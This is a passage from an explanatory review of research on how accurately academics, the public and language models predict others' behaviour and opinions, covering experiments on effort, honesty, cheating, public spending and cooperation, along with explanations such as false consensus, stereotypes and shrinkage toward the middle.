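Forecasters saw the three averages above and guessed the other 15. The researchers invited 314 academics, mostly behavioural economists and psychologists, and 208 gave complete forecasts. So did 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 Mechanical Turk workers who hadn't taken part in the experiment.

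Five randomly drawn forecasters were paid under a quadratic rule, each receiving $1,000 minus their mean squared error divided by 200. A drawn academic with a typical error would have received about $750, and one as accurate as the academics' combined forecast would have received about $940. If the researchers drew the five from the 213 academics who finished the survey, that extra accuracy raised an academic's expected payment by a little over $4.

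The table shows how many points the forecasts were off by and how well they ranked the 15 treatments. A rank correlation of 1 means the forecaster put all the treatments in the right order, and 0 means the order was no better than chance.

| Forecasters | Miss, individual | Miss, group's average forecast | Rank correlation, individual | Rank correlation, group's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
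| Academics | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Academics predicted the number of points people scored much more accurately than online workers did, but they ranked the treatments no better. The online workers' combined ranking was almost perfect. Random sets of 208 workers did nearly as well, so this wasn't only because there were more workers than academics.

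The workers ranked the treatments well but misjudged the overall level of the scores. A quarter of them gave forecasts that were at least 200 points too low on average across the 15 treatments. DellaVigna and Pope suspect this happened because the slider handles started towards the left.

The three scores shown to forecasters average 1,908, and a forecaster who predicted that number for all 15 treatments would have missed by about 129 points, less than the typical academic did. But this forecaster would not have ranked the treatments. Most of what individual academics knew was about the order of the treatments, and the noise in their forecasts more than cancelled the value of that knowledge for predicting the scores themselves.

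### What averaging can and can't remove

The academics' average forecast missed by only 93 points and was more accurate than 96% of the academics. For a typical treatment, 37% of academics were closer than the average forecast, but they were different people from one treatment to the next.

DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a simple model, in which each forecast is the sum of four parts:

forecast = true score + error shared by the whole group + the forecaster's own offset + noise

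Averaging people's guesses cancels the noise but not the error they share. A person's offset is their tendency to guess high or low on all 15 treatments. It doesn't affect how they rank the treatments, since it moves every guess by the same amount. Averaging removes the offset only if some people guess high and others low.

Averaging five of the academics' forecasts reduced the error from 169 points to 114, and averaging 20 reduced it to 99. If their errors had been pure noise, the figures would have been about 76 and 38. Most of the gain came from the first few forecasts, and averaging more than 20 lowered the error only to 93. Some of that remaining error is in the benchmark, since a forecaster who knew the true averages would still have missed the measured ones by about 22 points.

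The shared errors were sometimes large. When the bonus was one cent per 1,000 points, academics expected workers to score 1,657 points, but they scored 1,883. Academics also overestimated the effect of an unconditional 40-cent gift. They expected 1,709 points, but workers scored 1,602, not much more than with no bonus.

Averaging helped the online workers less in predicting levels because so many of them erred in the same direction. DellaVigna and Pope estimate that there are two types of forecasters. One guesses about 25 points too low with moderate noise, and the other guesses 193 points too low with more than twice as much noise. About 89% of academics belonged to the more accurate type, compared with 32% of online workers.

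### Which experts, and how much money?

Among the academics, full professors were slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and highly cited researchers did no better than others. Having written a paper on a treatment's subject or used Mechanical Turk for research made no difference. The academics had wrongly expected the most cited researchers to do better and PhD students to do worse.

One easy question did identify good forecasters. One of the 15 treatments paid four cents per 100 points, and forecasters could infer from the scores for one cent and ten cents that the answer lay between 2,029 and 2,175 (it was 2,132). Those who got this about right were also more accurate on the other treatments. DellaVigna and Pope combined this question with measures of effort and confidence to pick out the most promising fifth of the online workers. The average forecast of 20 such workers missed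 by 81 points, compared with 101 points for the average forecast of 20 academics. Recruiting and screening online workers is also much easier than recruiting 20 professors.

Higher stakes did not make online workers more accurate. Most competed for a handful of prizes of up to $100, worth a dollar or less per person on average. Another 258 could each earn up to $5, and the researchers made this payment more prominent. Under the payment formula, though, a worker with the group's average squared error would have earned nothing. Workers who rushed through the survey in under five minutes did much worse than the rest, so effort seems to matter even though this payment didn't increase it. Other randomised tests of payment, described earlier, have had mixed results.

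Pressing two keys is an odd task, and the forecasters spent only about 20 minutes on their predictions. DellaVigna and Pope think academics might have a larger advantage on questions about prices or health insurance, where economic knowledge matters more, or in games that researchers have already run many times, such as the dictator game.

### Lost wallets

Neither economists nor the public did well at predicting how honestly people would behave in one field experiment. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries, saying that they had found them on the street and were in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and business cards giving the owner's email address. Some contained no money and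 others contained the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many owners received an email within 100 days.

People reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money, and the rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, which people reported most often.

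They also asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results.

| | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets reported, three countries together | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| Public's average guess, United States | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| Economists' average guess, United States | 69% | 69% | 66% |

The first row pools three countries, so it isn't an exact benchmark for the guesses, but the American rate also rose at each step. Between the empty wallet and the fullest one, the public expected a fall of 18 points and the economists a fall of 3, while the pooled rate rose by 26. The economists' predicted change was closer to the actual one, but it was also in the wrong direction.

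The economists' average prediction was flat, but they also disagreed with one another. Among them, 49% predicted that people would report fewer wallets as the money increased, and 29% correctly predicted more. Among the public, the figures were 64% and 18%. A single economist was therefore more likely to predict the wrong direction than the right one, and averaging many economists' predictions would not have fixed this.

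The only payment for the public's guesses was a cash bonus for the most accurate people. Because this rewards standing out from rivals, it may have made some guesses more extreme, but it hardly explains why nearly two-thirds of people expected the same wrong direction. Cohn and colleagues mention no bonus for the economists, so they are best treated as unpaid. Any difference between the two groups could therefore reflect payment as well as expertise.

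Predictors seem to have thought mainly about temptation, which grows with the amount of money, and given little weight to the discomfort of feeling like a thief. In separate surveys in the three countries, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing when it contained more money.

### German professors and the German public

Economists did better on a question about public opinion. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2020 survey that asked 3,133 German adults whether the government should spend more on schools. One group first learned that spending was €7,300 per pupil, another could click to find out, and a third was not told. The researchers described this design to 127 economics professors and 1,024 other adults, who guessed what share of each group wanted higher spending. Both groups of forecasters were therefore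 predicting stated opinions, which committed respondents to nothing, rather than behaviour.

| | Told nothing | Told the figure | Could click for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted higher spending | 77% | 59% | 72% |
| Professors' average guess | 65% | 49% | 53% |
| Public's average guess | 47% | 41% | 40% |

Both groups guessed too low on all three questions. The professors' average guesses missed by 14 points overall and the public's by 27. Answering 50% to every question would have missed by 19 points, which is closer than the public's average.

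The results are more mixed for the gaps between the groups. Telling people the figure cut support by 18 points, while the professors expected a drop of 16 and the public expected 6. Letting people click to see the figure cut support by 5 points, because fewer than a quarter of them clicked. The professors expected a drop of 12 and the public expected 7. Grewenig and colleagues write that the experts anticipated both effects more accurately, but on these averages the public was closer on the second.

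Professors of education economics guessed much the same as their colleagues, so specialists had no advantage, as in the typing study. Neither the professors nor this part of the public appear to have been paid for accurate guesses.

The researchers then tried three ways of improving the public's guesses with about 5,100 more people, which brought the total to roughly 6,200:

- An anchor: people learned that 78% of respondents in a similar survey in 2019, who hadn't seen the spending figure, had wanted more spending.
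- A bonus of one euro if a randomly drawn prediction was close enough.
- Experience: people answered the spending question themselves before predicting others' answers.

The anchor worked best, raising the uninformed group's average guess from 47% to 53%, while the euro raised it to 50%. With adjustment for education and other differences, the anchor cut the average individual error, which started at around 30 points, by about 4 points. The euro cut it by about 1 point, which could be chance. Experience had no measurable effect. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, workers who tried the typing task before forecasting were slightly less accurate, with errors averaging 24 typing points more than those of workers who had first done an unrelated task.

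An improvement of 4 points is surprisingly small, because anyone who copied the anchor would have missed the uninformed group's 77% by only one point. Most people must have ignored the anchor, distrusted it or moved only part of the way towards it.

People's guesses varied with how they reasoned about as much as with the anchor. About half of the public said they had followed a gut feeling, and their average guess for the uninformed group was 44%. Those who drew on knowledge or worked the answer out guessed 57% on average. This is a correlation, so it may only show that better-informed people describe their thinking differently. People who said they had searched online were further from the truth, which makes sense because the survey was still running, so there was no result to find.

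### Language models as forecasters

Language models, computer systems trained on vast amounts of text, have become a third kind of forecaster. Researchers either ask a model directly what an experiment will find, or have it answer the experiment's questions as many different imaginary participants and compare the simulated groups.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, took the second approach with GPT-4, a model from 2023. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The effects derived from the simulated answers correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which was as accurate as or more accurate than the forecasts of human participants.

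A correlation of 0.85 means that the model generally predicted larger effects where the actual effects were larger. It is little evidence that the predicted sizes were right, because doubling every prediction would have left the correlation unchanged. The same distinction separated academics from online workers in the typing study. The comparison with people also depends on whether the model is compared with one person or with the average of many. In the typing study, individual academics' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.45 with the results, while the academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77. A simulated sample is already a kind of average, so beating a single forecaster would be a much easier test than beating the average of a hundred.

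*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's predictions with those of a group of 119 experts for one large experiment about emotions, gender and how people perceive each other. GPT-4 matched the experts, but its predecessor GPT-3.5 didn't.

Training a model on past experiments can further improve its predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies the model had never seen, its predicted spread of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before this training, and 13% closer than that of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. They did not compare the models with human forecasters.

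### Has the model already read the answer?

The main doubt about such scores is that a model may have seen the results in its training data, so it could be recalling them instead of predicting them without anyone noticing. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers knew how much of the answer material had leaked into training. The model appeared more accurate with each increase in leakage.

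Testing a model on unpublished experiments makes it less likely that its training data included the results. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 also predicted the results of unpublished studies, often more reliably than human experts did. A stricter test uses only results that appeared after the model's training ended.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models forecast the effects measured in economics trials, nearly all of them randomised. The models had no internet access and read the plans that researchers had registered in advance. Vivalt compared the forecasts with results first published in 2026, using 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

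The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on results from May 2026 onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, and the average miss was 0.098. For a yes-or-no question that half of people answer "yes", these distances are about 2.7 and 4.9 percentage points.

When most effects are small, even a poor forecast will usually miss by little, so Vivalt compared GPT-6 Astra with two simple rules. Always predicting no effect gave an average squared error of 0.040, always predicting the mean effect in the other papers gave 0.035, and the model's predictions gave 0.021. The model also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and they did about that often. Its ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

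Some leakage is still possible, since a result may circulate in a talk or draft before its recorded publication. Vivalt searched for earlier releases, prompted the models to flag any result they recognised, and repeated the analysis without the papers the models had forecast best. The models flagged no results in the papers used, though they did flag some in papers Vivalt had already excluded.

No human forecasters predicted the same trials, so this test doesn't show whether the model beats economists or the public. It also covered only differences between treatments, not what share of men, Russians or Republicans will cooperate, and the model may do worse on those questions. The same 2025 paper describes research in which models predicted the outcomes of economic field experiments well but were less accurate when gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

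A fair comparison would also have to give experts and models the same information. Vivalt's models were given the whole registered plan, and their forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer. DellaVigna and Pope's academics were given a paragraph on each treatment, and fewer than half clicked on the link to try the task.

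## Which errors recur, and what explains them?

Paid predictors have ranked nations in the wrong order and expected women to be more generous than men in games where the two behaved alike. Such mistakes are common outside economic games too. Bursztyn and Yang looked for patterns across the 434 beliefs in their review.

### Large errors, mostly on one side

The review counts a belief as correct if it is within half a standard deviation of the true value, which makes guesses about incomes, percentages and points on an opinion scale comparable. Most respondents were correct for only 20% of the beliefs, and for more than 30% of the beliefs, over three-quarters of respondents were wrong.

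The margin is narrow, though. If the guesses form a bell curve centred on the truth, and the half standard deviation comes from the spread of those guesses, only 38% of people count as correct. The review would then class most of the group as wrong even though its average is exactly right. Scatter among individuals could therefore produce much of the 20% figure. It is a poorer explanation when more than three-quarters are wrong, because a bell curve leaves that many people outside the margin only if its centre is about one standard deviation from the truth.

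The direction of the errors is better evidence of mistaken beliefs. Bursztyn and Yang count the people who guess too high and the people who guess too low, then divide the larger number by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 means that errors balance. The ratio was close to 1 in only about 10% of cases. It was above 1.5 in about 80% and above 2.5 in almost half, where at least 71% of the errors went in the same direction. In Europe, three times as many people overestimate the share of immigrants as underestimate it, and in the United States more than 11 times as many do.

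People also made larger errors about out-groups. Eight of the papers asked respondents the same question about their own group and another one, and for more than half of these questions, more people were right about their own group. Guesses about the other group varied more and were more concentrated on one side of the truth. For example, Democrats were 42% more likely than Republicans to estimate correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. Five of the eight papers concerned Democrats and Republicans, so this part of the review is mainly about American politics, but the paid bribery experiment in 18 nations found the same pattern when people guessed about foreigners and compatriots.

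Bursztyn and Yang's review provides much less evidence on paid guesses of behaviour than its size suggests. The 2021 draft covered 79 papers. Of their 302 main beliefs, 185 concern opinions, 76 concern characteristics such as income, and only 41 concern actions. Respondents could earn money for accuracy on just 64 of the 302. The review also leaves out laboratory experiments, where researchers have run most economic games.

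Publication bias may also make errors look more common than they are. Bursztyn and Yang included any paper that asked for beliefs about others, whether or not the beliefs were wrong, but a study that finds people well informed is probably harder to publish. They think this bias matters less for the one-sidedness of the errors, because most of the papers don't mention that pattern.

### Overestimating how many people cheat

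Errors also lean in one direction when guesses are compared with actual behaviour. *Beliefs versus Reality* (Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad, 2026) combined 31 comparisons from 11 experiments with 7,340 people. Americans had opportunities to lie for money and guessed what percentage of others would lie in the same situation. The guesses were 13.6 percentage points too high on average, according to *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026). About 64% of people overestimated by at least five points, and about a quarter underestimated.

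Martuza's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Moral Decisions* (2024), describes the experiments in an earlier version of the paper. In the most common kind, participants thought of a number, rolled a die and reported whether the two matched. In the version with numbers from one to six, reporting a match gave a chance of a bonus of up to £6. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest people match only one time in six, so any excess over 16.7% in the share of reported matches comes from lying.

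| Who guessed | What they guessed | Average guess | Actual | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 296 people about to play | Share who would report a match | 62.7% | 45.2% | +17.5 |
| About 600 people, told that others had played last week | Share who reported a match | 63.9% | 45.2% | +18.7 |
| About 600 people, told that others had played earlier that month | Share who reported a match | 63.2% | 45.2% | +18.0 |
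| 291 people about to play | Share who would falsely report a match | 49.3% | 25.1% | +24.2 |

A reported match rate of 45.2% implies that about 34% of the people who missed lied, because (45.2 − 16.7)/83.3 is 0.34. By the same calculation, a guess of 62.7% implies that 55% of them lied. For the last row, the researchers explained this arithmetic and asked directly about false reports, but people still guessed about twice the true figure, so confusion about the question is an unlikely cause.

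Payment did not remove the error either. For the guesses in the table, the five closest people each won £5, which is a poor rule because it rewards beating other guessers. The overestimate averaged 20.2 points in the nine comparisons from the die-roll experiments with a bonus. It averaged 12.5 points in eight earlier comparisons that used a similar game, for which Martuza describes no bonus. The games differed, so this doesn't show that payment made people more pessimistic.

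People overestimated cheating in some settings but not others. In one hypothetical scenario, a customer could leave a shop without mentioning that they had been charged too little. Three of the four average guesses were within three points of the truth, and the fourth was about ten points too high. Martuza suggests that people know more about ordinary shopping than about experimental games. When researchers handed in lost wallets, the American public overestimated how honest people would be with the empty ones and underestimated how honest they would be with the fullest. Predictors may react mainly to how tempting the money looks, which would make them most pessimistic about games in which a lie pays immediately.

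Alper, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues, in *Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly*, found that participants in Turkey, Canada and South Africa also tended to overestimate dishonesty, so the error isn't only American. Professional experience doesn't seem to eliminate it either. Dolan reports that 285 managers expected 55% of people to lie in the die game, 25 percentage points more than actually did.

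Another of Martuza's experiments separates distrust of opponents from distrust of people in general. Its 1,710 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, could lie about a die roll to earn 75 cents for somebody else. They overestimated lying by 35 points in the other party and by 26 points in their own. Most of the error about opponents was therefore not specific to the opposing party, but all of it would have looked like partisan hostility if the study had asked only about opponents.

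### Reasoning from one's own choice

When people know little about a group, they can start from what they would do themselves. In 1931 Katz and Allport noticed that the more cheating students admitted to, the more they expected of other students. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this pattern in *The "False Consensus Effect"* after finding it in four studies. In one, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that said "Repent". Those who agreed thought 63.5% of their peers would agree, while those who refused thought 23.3% would. People also thought a response that differed from their own revealed more about someone's personality. In a 1985 review, Mullen and colleagues found the effect in 115 studies.

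The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that this difference need not be a mistake. A person's own choice is evidence about the group, just like the choice of any other member picked at random. Suppose a student has no idea what share *p* of the group would wear the board, and thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she agrees to wear it, high values of *p* become more plausible, because a randomly picked member is more likely to agree when *p* is high. Each value now has a weight proportional to *p*, and her best guess is the weighted average

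∫*p*² d*p* / ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If she refuses, the weights are proportional to 1 − *p*, and the same calculation gives 1/3. Two sensible people in the same group should therefore guess 67% and 33%, purely because one agreed and the other refused.

Ross and colleagues' students gave guesses 40 points apart, not much more than Dawes's 33. But Dawes's figure is for someone who knows nothing about the group, and someone who knows more should rely less on a single case. If a student's earlier knowledge has the weight of *s* observed people, half of whom made each choice, the two guesses should differ by 1/(*s* + 1). That is 33 points for complete ignorance, where *s* is 2, but only five points when *s* is 19. So a gap of 40 points is hard to defend unless the students knew very little about their peers or thought that nearly all of them would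 make the same choice.

Engelmann and Strobel use a stricter definition, calling a consensus effect false only if people give their own choice more weight than the choice of another randomly selected person. In Engelmann and Strobel (2000), *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, 16 people at a time chose between two options, such as payment now or payment with 10% interest a month later. Then, for money, they guessed the choices of 11 others. In the half of the rounds where they first saw what four people had chosen, they gave their own choice too little weight.

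In their next experiment, reported in *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel showed that this result depends on how easy the information is to use. They put 128 students in Bonn into groups of four. Each student decided whether to hold a lottery that would take €2 from everyone in the group and give €10 to one of them. The students then guessed how many of the 12 people in three other groups had wanted a lottery, and an exact answer paid €15.

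In one version, students first learned how many people in their own group had chosen the lottery. All four members then had the same information, so those who had chosen the lottery should have guessed the same as those who hadn't. In seven of the nine groups with mixed choices, those who had chosen it guessed lower. In another version, students saw only their own earnings, from which they could work out how many other members had chosen the lottery. Someone who started with €10, chose the lottery and ended with €16 must have won once and paid for two lotteries, so exactly one other member had chosen it. In this version, those who had chosen the lottery guessed higher in all ten mixed groups, and in six of them by more than 3 out of 12.

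Students who had to work out others' choices from their own earnings spent less time on their guesses than those who saw the choices directly, 59 seconds compared with 77. Even a €15 prize didn't lead most of them to do the short calculation, probably because they never realised that their earnings contained useful information. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the false consensus effect comes from failing to process information, not from self-centredness.

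In a third version, 32 students also guessed, before learning anything about the other three members of their group, how many of them had chosen the lottery. Of the 23 students who had chosen it themselves, 21 expected at least two others to have done so. Of the nine who hadn't, six expected one or none. Payment alone therefore doesn't remove the ordinary effect. Most cross-sample predictors, like these students, guess without seeing anyone else's choices.

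Information about a few others didn't make the guesses more accurate. Students who saw the choices directly were off by an average of 3.1 people out of 12, compared with 2.7 for those who saw only their earnings. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that they relied too heavily on a very small sample.

### What one's own choice says about another group

A person's own choice is weaker evidence about another group than about their own. Suppose a woman cooperated and knows nothing else about how people behave. Her best guess is that 67% of women cooperate. If she thinks there is a chance *q* that men and women behave identically, and that otherwise her choice is no evidence about men, her best guess for men is *q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/2. That is 58% if *q* is one half and 50% if *q* is zero. If she had defected, her best guesses for men would be 42% and 50%.

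Bursztyn and Yang found that people's own answers were positively correlated with their guesses about their own group in the 17 papers that recorded both. The correlation was 0.38 between whether students donated to a charitable fund and the share of other students they thought had donated. When people guessed about an out-group, the correlation was negative, as if they assumed that outsiders were their opposites.

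Accurate guesses could produce the same negative correlation if a study pools two opposed groups. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, the two parties are equally large, and everybody knows these figures. Supporters of the policy are mostly Democrats, who correctly guess that 20% of Republicans support it. Opponents are mostly Republicans, who correctly guess that 80% of Democrats support it. The average guess about support in the other party is therefore 32% among supporters and 68% among opponents, although every guess is correct. Much of the review's evidence on out-groups concerns politics, so some of the negative correlation may reflect accurate political knowledge.

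Reasoning from one's own choice also doesn't fully explain why people overestimate dishonesty. A liar who used Dawes's logic would expect 67% of people to lie. An honest person would expect 33%, which is almost exactly right for the first die-roll experiment. Martuza found larger overestimates among people who had probably lied, but honest people overestimated too. Reasoning from one's own choice also can't explain why both men and women expected women to be more generous.

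### Stereotypes that exaggerate a real difference

Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed a theory of such beliefs in a 2016 paper called *Stereotypes*. In their account, people judge a group by the traits that distinguish it from another group, even when those traits are uncommon. A trait's representativeness is

*R* = (share of the group with the trait) / (share of the comparison group with the trait)

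People then overweight the traits with a high *R*. In a common version of the theory, a trait's believed share is its true share multiplied by *R*^θ, rescaled so that the believed shares add up to 100%. The number θ measures how strongly people stereotype. When it is zero, their beliefs are accurate.

Suppose 50% of group B and 40% of group A cooperate, and θ is 1. For B, the representativeness of cooperating is 50/40, or 1.25, and that of defecting is 50/60, or 0.83. The weights are 50 × 1.25 = 62.5 for cooperating and 50 × 0.83 = 41.7 for defecting. Cooperating has 60% of the total weight, so people believe that 60% of B cooperates.

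| | True share who cooperate | *R* for cooperating | *R* for defecting | Believed share who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 50% | 1.25 | 0.83 | 60% |
| Group A | 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 31% |

The formula turns a true gap of 10 points into a believed gap of 29. The distortion is greatest for traits that are rare but distinctive. If 1% of one group and 0.1% of another have a trait, the formula predicts that people will think about 9% of the first group has it. This would explain Ahler and Sood's finding that people greatly overestimate how many of each party's supporters have its stereotypical traits.

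The formula also predicts that beliefs about a group depend on which group it is compared with. When people compare B with a group C in which 60% cooperate, B's distinctive trait is defecting, and the believed share of cooperators in B falls from 60% to 40%. Researchers could test this by asking some predictors about B and A, and others about B and C. A study's choice of comparison group may therefore affect its results.

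But a stereotype of this kind can only exaggerate a real difference. If two groups behave identically, *R* is 1 for every trait and the formula predicts no distortion. It therefore can't explain why Exley and colleagues' predictors expected a gap in the prisoner's dilemma, since women and men online had cooperated equally often. The formula also can't reverse the order of two groups, as participants in the bribery experiment did with Russians and Americans.

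The theory can still help with these cases if people learn their stereotypes in one setting and apply them in another. Women may do more of the caring that people remember from childhood, and Exley and colleagues' experiments on memory suggest that such memories influence guesses about games. Russians report paying more bribes in daily life than Americans do. A predictor may therefore exaggerate a real difference and apply it to a game in which the difference is absent or reversed. This version of the theory is harder to test, because researchers would have to know which setting people have in mind.

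Beliefs about poverty and cheating may be another case. *Does resource scarcity increase self-serving dishonesty?* reports that most of the 658 people asked thought people in poorer countries are more willing to cheat. Data from 47 countries showed no such difference.

### Guesses that drift toward 50

Shrinkage toward the middle requires no view about any group. Suppose that predictors follow the rule

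guess = 0.5 × truth + 25

with everything in percentages. They overestimate anything below 50% and underestimate anything above it.

| Truth | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Signed error | +20 | +10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |

If 40% of one group and 60% of another cooperate, the rule gives guesses of 45% and 55%, which halves the gap. If 60% of both groups cooperate, it gives 55% for both, so it can't create a gap between groups that cooperate at the same rate.

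This pattern could have several causes. Unsure people may guess near the middle, and some payment rules encourage them to. Reasoning from one's own choice also pulls a group's average guess toward the middle. If everyone followed Dawes's logic from complete ignorance, the average guess would be one-third of the true percentage plus 33.3 percentage points. For something that 10% of people do, the average guess would be 37%. The group would appear to hold a badly mistaken belief even though each person had reasoned correctly.

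Shrinkage probably contributes to many of the errors about uncommon or nearly universal behaviour and opinions, including partisans' errors about adultery and fair elections. It would also lead people to overestimate cheating when fewer than half of people cheat.

A pull toward the middle of the scale can't be the whole explanation, because it never moves a guess past 50. The managers guessed that 55% of people would lie when about 30% did, and Exley and colleagues' online predictors guessed that 42% of male bystanders would split money equally when 81% did. Bursztyn and Yang also found that people were no more accurate when the truth lay near the middle, and that how one-sided the errors were had little to do with where the truth lay. Their comparisons are rough because they cover very different questions, but a strong general pull toward the middle should have shown up in them.

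Shrinkage toward 50% can create a false gap between two groups if people shrink their guesses about one more than the other. If 90% of each party value fair elections, people who know their own party well might move only a tenth of the way toward 50% and guess 86%. If they are much less sure about the other party, they might move 60% of the way and guess 66%. The 20-point gap would then reflect ignorance about the other party, not a hostile belief. Asking people how sure they are would help to detect this. In the few studies in Bursztyn and Yang's review that did so, confident people were more often right.

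### Beliefs that suit the believer

People may also believe what they would like to be true. These motivated beliefs are sincere, unlike expressive responding, so a bonus for accuracy may not change the answer.

A person who has just cheated, for example, has a motive to believe that everyone cheats. The larger overestimates among Martuza's probable liars fit this explanation, but they also fit Dawes's, since a liar's own lie is evidence about how others behave. To separate the two, researchers have to change the motive without changing the evidence. In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Di Tella and colleagues did this with a game in which one player divided tokens and the other could accept a side payment that shrank the total. Some dividers were allowed to take a larger share of the other player's tokens. These dividers did take more, and they were also more likely to believe that the other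 player would accept the side payment. The chance to take more seems to have made people think worse of those they were taking from.

Motives could also explain part of the difference between in-groups and out-groups, as Bursztyn and Yang suggest, if people enjoy thinking that their own side shares their views. But group loyalty can't explain all the common errors, because some of them make people's own group look worse. Men expected men to be less generous than women, and partisans in Martuza's study overestimated lying in their own party by 26 points.

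People may instead believe that others are dishonest because this lets honest people feel better than average, or because it guards against being cheated. Martuza considers the second motive unlikely in the die game, because the lies cost the researchers money and did not harm the predictors. None of these experiments varied how much predictors gained from feeling superior, so the first motive remains possible.

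### When the benchmark is wrong

A guess can also look mistaken because the benchmark is wrong. In their review, Bursztyn and Yang treat what people say about themselves as the truth, but they point out that on stigmatised subjects, what people say about others may be more accurate. Brownback and colleagues found that people also overstate their generosity, so a predictor who guessed the real rate of giving would look too cynical when compared with what people claim to give.

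Martuza's scenarios about shops compared predictions with what people said they would do. If people understated their own dishonesty, predictors who seemed too pessimistic about fraudulent returns may have been closer to the truth than those answers were.

Predictors can also err because people hide their opinions from one another, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose most members of a group privately approve of women working outside the home, but each keeps quiet for fear of the others' disapproval. Anyone who judges by what people say in public will underestimate the support that an anonymous survey reveals, though they may be right about what people would say to a neighbour. When only one view is stigmatised, everyone errs in the same direction, so pluralistic ignorance could explain some of the one-sided errors in the review. It matters less for anonymous games, where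 players have no audience.

The behaviour being predicted can itself vary with how researchers measure it. In Martuza's first die-roll experiment, 53.0% of the people who rolled before guessing about others reported a match, compared with 45.2% of those who guessed first. The average guess of 62.7% was therefore either 9.7 or 17.5 points too high, depending on which group it is compared with. The 7.8-point difference between the groups is nearly twice its standard error of about four points. It could be chance, or guessing about other people's honesty could have made some participants more honest.

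Predictors can also score badly because the sample is unrepresentative. For the partisan experiment, Martuza recruited only people whose previous work on the survey site had an approval rate of at least 95%. These people may be more careful and more honest than the average voter. As in the 18-nation bribery study, predictors who pictured a typical person instead of the people in the sample could have scored badly even if they were right about the population. Telling predictors how the researchers recruited the target group would reduce this error, though they may not know how to use the information.

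Researchers who borrow a benchmark from published work inherit any mistakes in it. Data Colada, a blog on which behavioural scientists check published research, examined a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of experiments on dishonesty. In one experiment, participants could choose between a game that allowed cheating and one that didn't. Everyone who chose the first game cheated, so the meta-analysis recorded a dishonesty rate of 100%. But only 47% of participants had chosen that game, so 47% would have been a more meaningful figure.

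The comparison of rich and poor countries in *Does resource scarcity increase self-serving dishonesty?* also relies on a meta-analysis of dishonesty experiments, probably the same one. One wrong entry hardly changes an average over hundreds of experiments, but could greatly change the figure for a country with only one or two.

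## Do people act on these beliefs, and does correcting them help?

If a paid guess is a real belief, it should help explain what the guesser does. A man who thinks his neighbours disapprove of women having jobs should be less willing to help his wife find one, and more willing once he learns that most of them approve. If his behaviour doesn't change, he may never have believed his guess, or his belief may not have affected his decision.

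Correcting people's guesses about others may not change their behaviour, even if the guesses were real beliefs, because beliefs about others don't matter for every choice. In a public goods game, for example, a player who cares only about money contributes nothing, whatever the others do. But if a correction does change behaviour, and changes it most among people whose guesses were furthest off, the guesses were probably real beliefs.

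### Why a correlation isn't enough

People who cooperate usually expect more cooperation than people who don't, but their expectations may not be the reason they cooperate. Suppose half of a group cooperates, and nobody's choice depends on what they expect of others. If each person treats their own choice as evidence about the group, as Dawes described, the cooperators guess that 67% cooperate and the rest guess 33%. Guesses then correlate perfectly with choices without having influenced them. The same pattern can arise when selfish people guess low to excuse their own choice.

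An experiment can separate these explanations by changing what a random half of the participants expect. In the imaginary group, telling half the people the true figure would change their guesses but not their choices.

### Raising expectations in four countries

*Who Cooperates?* (2017) reports an experiment with 8,500 people in representative samples from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants played a public goods game, and the researchers randomly varied how much cooperation each person expected from others. People who expected more cooperation contributed significantly more. Because the variation was random, people's tendency to predict others' behaviour from their own choices can't explain the difference.

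The researchers also looked at how much each person would contribute depending on how much others gave. Almost half of the population were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. On average, they were richer, younger and better educated than the rest. If only half of people respond to what others give, a ten-point rise in expected contributions would raise the average contribution by about five points, even if every conditional cooperator matched the rise in full.

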